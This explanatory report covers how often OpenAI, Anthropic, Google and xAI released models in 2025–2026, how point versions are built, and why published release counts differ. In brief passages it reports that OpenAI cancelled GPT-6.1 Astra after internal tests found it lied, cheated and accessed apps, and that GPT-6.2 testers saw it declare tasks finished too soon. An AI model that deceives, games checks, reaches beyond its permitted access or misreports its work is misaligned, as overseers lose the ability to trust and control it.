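# Faster releases, point versions and changing leads among frontier AI labs, 2025–2026

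## What a model release is and how releases used to be spaced

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and increasingly carries out whole tasks on a computer, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Four American companies make many of the best-known models: OpenAI (the GPT models, which run inside ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which by September 2026 called itself SpaceXAI. People in the field call them frontier labs because their models are at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. In 2025 and 2026, these four released models more often than before, gave most of them version numbers that marked small steps, and overtook one another on public rankings every few weeks.

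### From training run to release

Suppose a lab wants to build a model called Heron 3. It starts with a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, and a collection of text and other data. The long first stage of training is called pretraining. Software feeds the network passages from the collection, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. After each batch of passages, the software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This process runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips.

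Pretraining produces a base model. Heron 3's can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with five more, since many documents contain lists of questions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. The lab trains the network further on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. The network attempts a task many times, a checker marks the attempts (for example, by testing whether the code runs or the sum is right), and the software adjusts the network's numbers to make the better attempts more likely.

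Labs publish little about either stage, but SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) briefly describes both. Grok 4.7 has a new base model, larger than Grok 4.6's. The company then gave it a longer reinforcement learning run on a harder mix of tasks, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

During training, the lab saves copies of the network's numbers, called checkpoints. Checkpoints protect against a crash and let engineers compare versions, go back a step, or start a new round of post-training from an earlier state. The lab picks one checkpoint to release to customers, and it can change its pick late. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI believed that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra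 and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). If so, they had tested an earlier checkpoint than the one the public received.

Version names provide further evidence about this last stretch. In a table kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the identifier of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 contains the date 1 November 2025, but the model's release date is 24 November. The gap is 14 days for Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The date in the identifier most likely marks the day Anthropic fixed the version, with final checks and preparation filling the gap, but the identifiers alone cannot confirm this. Developers call a fixed, dated version a snapshot, and they can request it by name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. xAI offers both and recommends the alias to most users.

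The time between a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and its release partly shows how long a lab takes to turn data into a product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for developers, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 126 days later. Grok 4.7 has a cutoff in May 2026 and was released on 21 September, also roughly four months later. This measure leaves out work done before the cutoff. Pretraining may have started long before then, and a lab can add fresher data late in the process.

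A model's release is the day people outside the company can first use it. For Heron 3, they can do so through a chat product, where a person types and reads, or through the developer interface (API), where other companies pay by the token for their software to send requests to the model. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI opened both routes for GPT-6.2 at once on 17 November 2026, along with its coding tool Codex.

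Often a model has no single release day. A lab may announce a model long before anyone can try it. Epoch AI's table gives OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Or the lab may begin with a few customers. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on launch day and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out on 30 September 2026, but the company dated its general availability to 13 October, when it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A count of releases therefore has to date limited and general release separately. Labels don't help much with this, since Google Cloud's *Google models* still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro under "preview"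 in late November 2026, nine months after developers could first call it.

### Versions, tiers and flagships

Suppose a lab releases Heron 3, then an improved Heron 3.1, and later Heron 4. Heron 4 is a major version because the whole number has changed, while Heron 3.1 is a point version because only the decimal has. No outside body sets rules for this, so each lab numbers its models as it likes. A lab can also use a new whole number to send a message. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the likely onset of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Grok 4.7, by contrast, got a new base model, but its version number rose by only a single decimal.

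Labs also sell each family in several sizes or price classes, called tiers. The dearest tier handles the hardest problems, while the cheap ones suit work that a business needs done quickly and in bulk. The flagship is the most capable tier that a lab offers to the general public at a given time. In late November 2026 the four families looked like this, with standard prices, before any introductory discount, in US dollars for a million tokens sent to the model and a million tokens received from it:

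| Lab | Flagship | Price, in / out | Other tiers in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | $2 / $6 | none for text and code |

The OpenAI row shows that a version number can belong to a single tier rather than the whole family. Shortly before the November release, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommended GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna together. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* then announced new versions of only those two tiers, so Astra went from 6 to 6.2 with no 6.1 in between. A count of GPT-6 releases will therefore differ from a count of Astra releases.

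Anthropic's flagship carries a lower version number than its cheaper tiers. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Fable at 5.2 and Haiku, the cheapest, at 5.5. The decimals order models only within a tier, and Anthropic tells developers to read a model's tier from a separate API field instead of guessing it from the name. Fable also shows why the definition of a flagship mentions the general public. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the company releases one underlying model in two packages. Claude Mythos goes to trusted organisations that work on cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Fable, which has added safeguards, goes to everyone else.

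Google changed its naming scheme in 2026. Its older models combine a decimal with a tier name, as in Gemini 3.8 Flash, which remained on sale. The Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements, and Google can release a new one without changing the number. The table makes the flagship look clearer than it is. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, placed Neon below Carbon in the lineup. Neon's standard price of $3 and $15 is also lower than Carbon's, although an introductory offer of $2 and $10 made Carbon cheaper until 30 November. Yet Neon scored a point higher than Carbon on a widely used index. Google Cloud labels both as frontier models, and it describes Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, in the same words as Carbon. xAI has the simplest arrangement, with one model for code and everything else.

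### Benchmarks, leaderboards and system cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known solutions that anyone can use to score a model. Once the strongest models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated and its scores no longer separate them. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by the votes of people who compare their answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. Gemini 4 Neon came third on that index on its release, with 61 points, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A leaderboard rank applies to a model at a particular setting, and Neon got its score at the highest of its four "thinking levels", which control how much work the model does before it answers.

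A system card is a lab's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls its counterpart a model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes as a simple, structured overview of how the company designed and evaluated a model. Google last updated the card for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, the day of the model's general release.

### The rhythm from 2020 to early 2024

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, about 33 months later. In between, it released GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022, so point versions predate the faster releases of 2025–2026. But people were waiting for the next whole-number version. GPT-4 then ranked first for roughly a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

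Rivals caught up with GPT-4 within 21 days of one another in early 2024. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, Willison (2024) listed four models that performed near or above GPT-4's level, and by his reckoning there had been none a month earlier. Google released Gemini 1.5 on 15 February, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Large on 26 February. Anthropic followed with Claude 3 Opus on 4 March, and the start-up Inflection with Inflection-2.5 on 7 March.

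Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, relied on published benchmarks and on what he called "vibes", the impressions of people who used the models heavily. He did not think all four clearly beat GPT-4. He rated Claude 3 Opus highest and had already made it his default for several kinds of work, mostly because it wrote good code. Microsoft took over much of Inflection on 21 March, two weeks after Inflection's model appeared, and Willison thought further development of that model unlikely. Still, the dates mark the end of a period in which one model could go a year without a rival.

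The 33 months separate two major versions from one company, whereas the 21 days cover one release each from four companies, so the figures do not show that any single lab sped up. With enough labs, new models can arrive every week even if each lab takes a year to produce one. A release interval, the number of days between two successive releases, therefore means little without a counting rule for whose releases count, in which tiers, and whether a limited release is enough.

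Labs now release models more often than they used to, by either way of counting. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models in the 49 days to 18 November 2026. Dates and technical documents can partly establish how much shorter the intervals have become and how labs shortened them. It is harder to establish who leads at a given moment and for how long, and harder still to determine how much the pace compromises safety testing and disrupts the people and software that depend on a model.

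## How far the interval between releases has shortened

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship, on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. In between, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. If these cheaper tiers count, the average interval falls from 75 days to just under 19, with individual intervals of 19, 7, 27 and 22 days. Artificial Analysis reported the shortest of these in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026).

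### The arithmetic of an average interval

Suppose a lab releases models on dates t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. The intervals are t₁ − t₀, t₂ − t₁ and so on. When you add them up, every date in the middle cancels, which leaves

mean interval = (tₙ − t₀) / n

The mean interval between releases depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases. It changes if a release is added or dropped, but not if one in the middle moves by a few weeks. The median, which is the middle value when the intervals are sorted by length, also depends on the dates in between, but one very long gap hardly affects it.

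The intervals around GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, depend on which release date is used. Epoch AI dates its release to 5 February 2026, but developers could not call it through the API until 24 February, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The intervals before and after it are 56 and 28 days with the first date, and 75 and 9 days with the second. The mean is 42 days either way. Excluding the model because it is a specialist leaves a single interval of 84 days.

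Because these series are short, a single decision by a lab can also change the result a lot. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it over safety concerns from internal testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A release on any day that month would have split the 75-day interval into two, averaging 37.5 days.

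### Dated releases from four labs

The table shows the number of days between consecutive releases within individual model lines. The OpenAI dates come mostly from the company's changelog and announcements. Most of the Anthropic, Google and xAI dates up to June 2026 are second-hand, taken from Epoch AI's table. The dates for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 whose title translates in part as "a new flagship every six days on average". The date for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

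| Line of models | Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flagship | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), 5.1 (13 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec), 5.3-Codex (5 Feb 2026), 5.4 (5 Mar), 5.5 (23 Apr), 5.6 Sol (9 Jul), 6 Astra (3 Sep), 6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Opus 4 (22 May 2025), 4.1 (5 Aug), 4.5 (24 Nov), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
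| Anthropic, Fable | Fable 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 153, with Fable 5.1 in between |
| Google, large models | Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 Jun 2025), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), 4 Argon (30 Sep) | 154, 93, 223 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash (17 Jun 2025), 3 (17 Dec), 3.5 (19 May 2026), 3.6 (about 23 Jul), 3.7 (13 Aug), 3.8 (2 Sep) | 183, 153, about 65, about 21, 20 |
| xAI, Grok | Grok 4 (9 Jul 2025), 4.3 Beta (17 Apr 2026), 4.7 (21 Sep) | 282, 157, with other versions in between |

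Some of these dates are less certain than they appear. The GPT-5.6 date is the day OpenAI opened the family to developers generally; using an earlier limited launch would shorten the interval before it and lengthen the one after. Google's dates mix finished models with previews. Even a well-documented launch can be recorded under two dates. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator that copies OpenAI's notices, has separate entries for GPT-6.2 on 17 and 18 November, so counting entries would give two releases a day apart.

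### The flagships

OpenAI's release intervals from GPT-5 onwards have a mean of 58 days and a median of 56. If anything, they lengthen slightly, with the first four averaging 53 days and the last four 64.

OpenAI's releases were an average of 72 days apart in 2025, counting GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In 2026, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average fell to 57 days. Including o3 is debatable, because it belonged to a separate line of reasoning models and was not a successor to GPT-4.5. Without it, the 2025 average is 96 days and the fall looks much steeper.

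The intervals between Anthropic's Opus releases shortened more clearly. The three that ended by 5 February 2026 averaged 86 days, and each lasted at least 73. The four after that averaged 57 days, with none longer than 70. Neither group shows an obvious trend, so a single step down fits these dates about as well as a gradual acceleration does.

Opus has not been Anthropic's flagship since 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 replaced it, 12 days after the release of Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 followed over the next 153 days, an average interval of about 77 days regardless of when Fable 5.1 came out. Since June, a customer who always wants Anthropic's best public model has therefore waited longer between upgrades than one who stays with Opus. Over the whole of 2026, the average intervals are almost the same, at 55 days for the flagship and 57 for Opus. The flagship average for 2025 is 91 days, counting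 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, which Epoch AI describes as a flagship of its time, and continuing through the Opus releases.

xAI's record has more gaps. Grok went from 4 to 4.7 in 439 days. If the company released one model for each step in the decimal, the average was 63 days, and the pace quickened from about 94 days a step before Grok 4.3 Beta to about 39 after it. But a version number is weak evidence that its predecessor ever came out, as the missing GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

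If only whole-number versions count, OpenAI has sped up a great deal. GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 33 months, GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29, and GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took 13. Anthropic's interval has changed much less. Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 took 444 days, and Opus 4 to Opus 5 took 428 (or 383 to Fable 5, if the first Claude 5 model in any tier counts). At xAI the interval has grown. Grok 4 arrived less than five months after xAI announced the Grok 3 family in February 2025, but xAI had still not released Grok 5 by the end of November 2026, almost 17 months after Grok 4. Labs choose version numbers freely, so these intervals partly reflect naming habits. Still, nearly all the extra releases at Anthropic and xAI are point versions.

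### Counting every tier

Anthropic's average interval between releases is 74 days for Opus models alone and 43 days when its other models are included. Epoch AI's table lists ten Anthropic release days from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026. Six were for Opus models, and the other four were for Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5.

Anthropic's releases across all tiers also became more frequent. They came 55 days apart on average in 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, and 31 days apart in 2026, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. The average interval shortened by around 40 per cent, about the same as for the top tier alone.

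OpenAI's average interval, by contrast, did not shorten. Its changelog for 2025 lists 13 days on which it released a new text model for general use, from o3-mini on 31 January to GPT-5.2 on 11 December, an average interval of 26 days. In 2026 there were 12 such days, from GPT-5.2-Codex on 14 January to GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and the average was 28 days. Both counts include smaller models and coding versions but exclude audio, image and open-weight models and specialised previews for search or computer use. The burst of releases that began with GPT-6 Astra looks dramatic partly because it followed 56 quiet days.

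Several of OpenAI's 2025 releases belonged to separately named lines, such as o1-pro, o3-pro and GPT-4.1. By late 2026, nearly all its releases carried the same family number and a tier name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents that model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol. A year earlier, a new mid-range model might well have had its own name.

A stricter count could also include the changes OpenAI makes to models without changing their version numbers. On 10 February 2026 it updated GPT-5.2 Instant, the quick-answering version in ChatGPT, to make its replies more measured, according to its release notes (OpenAI, 2026). It also pointed chat-latest, its alias for the model running in ChatGPT at the time, to a new snapshot on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August, so users got a changed model each time.

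### Google's fast small models and its late large one

In the summer of 2026 Google released Flash models, its smaller, faster and cheaper line, more quickly than ever before, but did not release its large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said it would arrive in June. It was still in testing in July, and Google's website listed it as "coming soon" on 3 September, according to Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*.

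Google released four Flash models in 106 days, from Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, with an average interval of 35 days. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August, three weeks after its predecessor, which puts Gemini 3.6 Flash at about 23 July. The first interval was about nine weeks, and the next two were about three weeks each. Since Gemini 2.5 Flash, each interval between Flash releases has been shorter than the one before, which is not true of OpenAI's flagships or Claude Opus.

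People who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, cited by Shao, said that changing a Flash model takes less computing capacity than changing a larger Pro model, so several research teams can try different approaches at once. Google also discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. If that is right, the faster Flash releases helped delay Pro, because each better Flash model raised the standard a new Pro model had to beat.

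Google had a commercial motive too. Its developer interfaces were handling about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and computing capacity was short. That favours a model that does a lot of work cheaply. (Google also credited AI agents with speeding up work on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a claim that belongs with the causes of the pace.)

In August, Axios raised the possibility that Google would drop 3.5 Pro and make its next large release a Gemini 4 model. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 30 September, 223 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 236 days if measured to Argon's general availability. That is the longest interval between large Google models in the table, and it covers the months when Google released Flash models most frequently. Despite these frequent releases, Google's best model in early September, 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

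From Argon onwards, the large models also came out quickly, with the four Gemini 4 releases about 16 days apart on average. Because these are separate models in one family, the comparable OpenAI figure is the 19 days between releases across Astra, Sol, Luna and Terra, not the 75 days between Astra models.

### Why published counts differ

The shortest intervals cited are for several companies combined. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 releases from seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot) between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. He included text and reasoning models and counted a family of models launched on the same day as one release. The average interval between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

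Segreto himself warns that much of this fall is a composition effect: more labs joined the race. The arithmetic is simple, because release rates add. A lab that releases every T₁ days makes 1/T₁ releases a day, and a second lab adds 1/T₂. The interval of the combined stream is

T = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

and every further lab adds another term below the line. Seven labs that each release a model every 56 days produce one every 8 days between them. That is Segreto's figure for 2026, and 56 days is close to the flagship intervals at OpenAI and Anthropic. The stream can look almost daily while each lab takes eight weeks.

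Segreto's figures for single labs avoid this problem. He puts Anthropic's interval between releases at 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's at 103, 52 and 35. He calls these flagship releases, but his Anthropic figures hold only if other tiers are counted. With Sonnet and Haiku models included, Epoch AI's dates give the same 55 days for 2025 and come within two days of his figure for 2026. Opus models alone came 56 days apart in the first half of 2026, about twice his figure. OpenAI's flagships from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 came 51 days apart, against his 35, while counting every tier gives 28 days for 2026 as a whole. He apparently counts more than OpenAI's flagships but not every release.

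His opening comparison also wrongly gives the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 29 months. That gap, from mid-2020 to March 2023, was 33 months, and 29 months is the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The error doesn't affect his later averages.

A second widely shared count covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 新智元, an animated chart that drew nearly a million views on X gave an average interval of 73 days in 2023 and 18 in 2026. The outlet itself counted eight Anthropic flagships and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September 2026, or 14 in 265 days, an average of one every 19 days. Anthropic averaged one every 33 days and OpenAI one every 44.

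"Flagship" is again used loosely. Anthropic released only five Opus models in that period, so three of the eight must come from other tiers. 新智元 also reports that Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, but its examples, Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, are 57 and 60 days apart. The six-day figure in the title comes from adding at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers, which makes 42 in the same 265 days.

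People have used both counts to forecast a new model every day. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted this would happen by early 2027. Segreto's combined trend reaches one a day around 2029, but he thinks single labs would take longer, with Anthropic getting there around 2031 and OpenAI around 2033. Google's interval widened in 2026, and if that trend continued, Google would never release a model every day. Segreto doubts these dates because part of the last halving came from labs no longer saving improvements for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. OpenAI's interval across all tiers has held steady at 26 to 28 days, which supports his doubt.

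### Which shortening survives

By most ways of counting releases, the interval between them at OpenAI and Anthropic has shortened since 2023 and 2024. Segreto's average interval for each lab fell by about half between 2024 and 2025 alone. The chart of the two companies together shows a fourfold drop from 2023 to 2026, which new entrants cannot explain because the chart covers the same two companies throughout. Extra tiers explain some of the drop, but the flagships also came faster. OpenAI and Anthropic now release one roughly every eight weeks, whereas GPT-4 and GPT-4o (announced in May 2024) came 14 months apart, with only an interim update to GPT-4 between them. If point versions are ignored, however, OpenAI has sped up but Anthropic has barely changed.

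The further shortening from 2025 to 2026 was less widespread. Anthropic's intervals shortened for its flagship, for Opus and across all tiers. OpenAI's flagship releases came somewhat closer together, but its releases as a whole did not. The size of the flagship change depends on how o3 is treated. Google released small models more often, while its large models came further apart until the end of September.

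The intervals of one or two weeks come from counting more tiers and more labs. A company that tested every new model from every developer in 2026 did face a release about once a week, but someone who used only OpenAI's flagship got five new versions after GPT-5.3-Codex, between February and mid-November.

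## How a point version is built and numbered

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol. Nobody pretrains a large network in a week, so either OpenAI made the second model through quicker changes, or it began work on that model long before releasing the first. A lab can make a point version in four ways: give the same base model more post-training, train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, change the tools and settings around the model, or pretrain a new base model. Labs often combine these methods and rarely say how much they used each one.

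### More post-training on the same base

The lab can continue training from the checkpoint it released, or go back to the base model and repeat post-training with better material. Either way, it keeps the result of the long pretraining run. Engineers collect tasks that Heron 3 fails, write checkers for them and run more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning runs in rounds, and the software updates the network only after the checker has marked a whole batch of attempts. If each attempt takes half an hour, 1,000 updates take 500 hours, or about three weeks. If each attempt takes four hours, the same number of updates takes more than five months. More chips allow more attempts in each round but don't make any single attempt shorter. Labs can recover some of this time by starting new attempts before the slowest old ones finish, although the network then learns partly from attempts made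 by a slightly older version of itself.

Google has disclosed one clear case, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google released it on 21 July 2026 and made it by fine-tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash (training the finished model a little further) to find, validate and patch security flaws. Gemini 3.5 Flash had come out 63 days earlier.

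Google's description of Gemini 3.8 Flash is vaguer. Box (2026), a software company that offers the model to its own developers, repeats Google's statement that 3.8 Flash is the next iteration in the Gemini 3 family and builds on 3.7 Flash. "Builds on" could mean that Google continued training from 3.7's checkpoint, or that it reused the data and methods on the same base model. Google most likely did more post-training, since 3.8 Flash arrived only 20 days after 3.7 Flash, but this is an inference.

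### A smaller model trained on a larger one

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) supplies the training material for a smaller one (the student). Take a passage that begins "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary text gives the student one correct next token, "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 per cent, Sydney 6 and Melbourne 2, with the rest spread over other tokens. The software then adjusts the student to reduce

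L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If p is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, the sum shrinks to the usual pretraining error. With a teacher, the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right, so it gets more out of each passage. A simpler method skips the probabilities. The teacher writes complete answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and the student trains on the text.

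Distillation saves time because the student is small. A network with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers) needs roughly a tenth of the computation per token. If the lab already has a small base model, it can train that model on the teacher's answers in days or weeks. Distillation throughout pretraining takes longer because it produces a new small base model. Google has said that it used distillation for the smaller Gemini 2.5 models, including Flash, and stored only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position to save space.

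The order of the GPT-6 releases looks like distillation. The large model, Astra, came out 19 days before the cheaper Sol and Luna. Sol handles complex work such as coding, and Luna does clerical tasks in bulk. Both cost half as much as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, according to the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests on conversations where users had flagged mistakes, GPT-6 Sol made about half as many errors as its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later at a fifth of Astra's token prices, and OpenAI said it performed close to Astra on professional work and autonomous coding tasks.

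OpenAI, however, attributes the lower prices to how it runs the models. It credits caching, which saves the results of processing text that a customer sends repeatedly, and more efficient inference, the computing that a trained model does for each request. Neither shows which model, if any, OpenAI used to train Sol. OpenAI could have trained all three sizes side by side and released the largest first. It had already previewed three sizes of GPT-5.6 together in June, so it can have a whole family ready at once.

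GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after its predecessor, so development of the two Sol models almost certainly overlapped. If a lab starts a new version every three weeks and each takes nine weeks to make, customers see a release every three weeks. OpenAI had trained and tested the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra by 30 September, 27 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that work on those two models overlapped too. A version can therefore take longer to build than the interval between releases.

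### New tools and reasoning settings

A lab can improve a model's results without changing its weights. It can let the model reason for longer before answering, give it a search engine or a place to run code, or have it hand parts of a job to copies of itself. GPT-5.6 came with two such settings. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*, "Max" allows more reasoning than earlier levels did, and "Ultra" lets the model start sub-agents. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the more expensive Opus 5.5 on agentic coding, which the company attributed to Sonnet's ability to start several agents within a cost limit.

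Engineers can change a setting in an afternoon, but checking the effects may take days or weeks. The change usually comes with some post-training, because models use a new tool badly until they have been trained with it.

Within six weeks, Google's Flash models went from taking fewer reasoning steps to taking more. Constellation Research reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash took fewer reasoning steps and made fewer tool calls than 3.5 Flash, which made it cheaper to use. Gemini 3.8 Flash takes extra reasoning steps, calls tools repeatedly on complex tasks and may use more tokens, according to tbreak, a technology site. Google presented both as upgrades, but some of 3.8's improvement may come from doing more work on each task, which the version number doesn't show. Comparing the models at equal token use would show how much. Developers who want to save tokens can lower 3.8's effort level or stay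 on 3.7, which Google still supports.

### A new base

Pretraining a large base takes far longer, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. A common estimate of the computing needed is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters that the network uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The network needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the software needs about four more to work out the correction. Dividing C by the speed of the chips gives the time.

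Suppose Heron 3 uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and doing useful work 40 per cent of the time, finishes in about 35 days. If Heron 4 has twice the parameters and twice the data, it needs four times as many operations, and the same cluster takes 139 days. The lab can shorten the run by adding chips, if it can get them, but it also has to prepare the extra data and test designs on small networks beforehand. Afterwards it has to repeat the post-training, because the new base doesn't inherit the skills the old network learned there, though the lab can reuse the same examples and checkers.

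### Google's two schedules in July 2026

Google ran a fast schedule and a slow one at the same time, and its chief executive described both. On 22 July 2026, the day after Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had started pretraining Gemini 4, its most ambitious run so far. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* reported that he also said the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models".

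An analyst then asked how Google could speed up its releases. According to a transcript of the call held by Google's parent company, Alphabet, Pichai replied that Gemini 4 would be "a baseline on top of which you will see us rapidly iterate". He said Google planned to release models "almost at a monthly cadence" while it built Gemini 4. Pichai spoke of model releases in general, but his examples were 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. 9to5Google took the monthly pace to apply to Flash, and The Decoder, a German news site, observed that it apparently did not include the overdue 3.5 Pro. The next two Flash models arrived faster than monthly, after 23 and 20 days.

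In Pichai's account, a lab occasionally trains a large base and builds many quick versions from it. His claim that Google needed a larger base to catch up should be treated with some caution, because he was explaining a late model to investors. Reports about 3.5 Pro partly support him, since they describe a quicker fix that failed at least once. In late June Google changed the data it was using to train Gemini to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*.

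Small models can still perform well. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* that Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than larger models on several benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol also came close to Astra. But 3.8 Flash won on particular tests, while Pichai was talking about the frontier as a whole. GPT-6.1 Sol came out after Astra and may have learned from it. If it did, a large base helped make its performance possible, so it is poor evidence that a lab can do without one.

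Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 70 days after Pichai said that pretraining had started. Based on past releases, 9to5Google had expected Gemini 4 in November or December. Seventy days is long enough for a 35-day run like Heron 3's, followed by post-training and testing, but too short for a 139-day run. Google may have been well into the run by July, or Argon may be a smaller or earlier member of the family than the model Pichai had in mind. The gap left by 3.5 Pro also gave Google a reason to hurry. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Google might promote Gemini 4 early to fill that gap, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the apparent shelving of 3.5 Pro.

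Three more Gemini 4 models followed within seven weeks of Argon, as one would expect if the new base became a baseline. The shared base is again an inference, drawn from their common name and close release dates.

### What a version number promises in software

Many programmers number their software by a convention called semantic versioning. A version has three parts, as in 2.4.1. The last part rises when the developers fix a bug, so 2.4.2 should do everything 2.4.1 did. The middle part rises when they add a feature without breaking existing ones. The first part rises when they make a change that can break programs written for the earlier version. A company can install 2.5.0 with little worry, but has to check its own code before it moves to 3.0.0.

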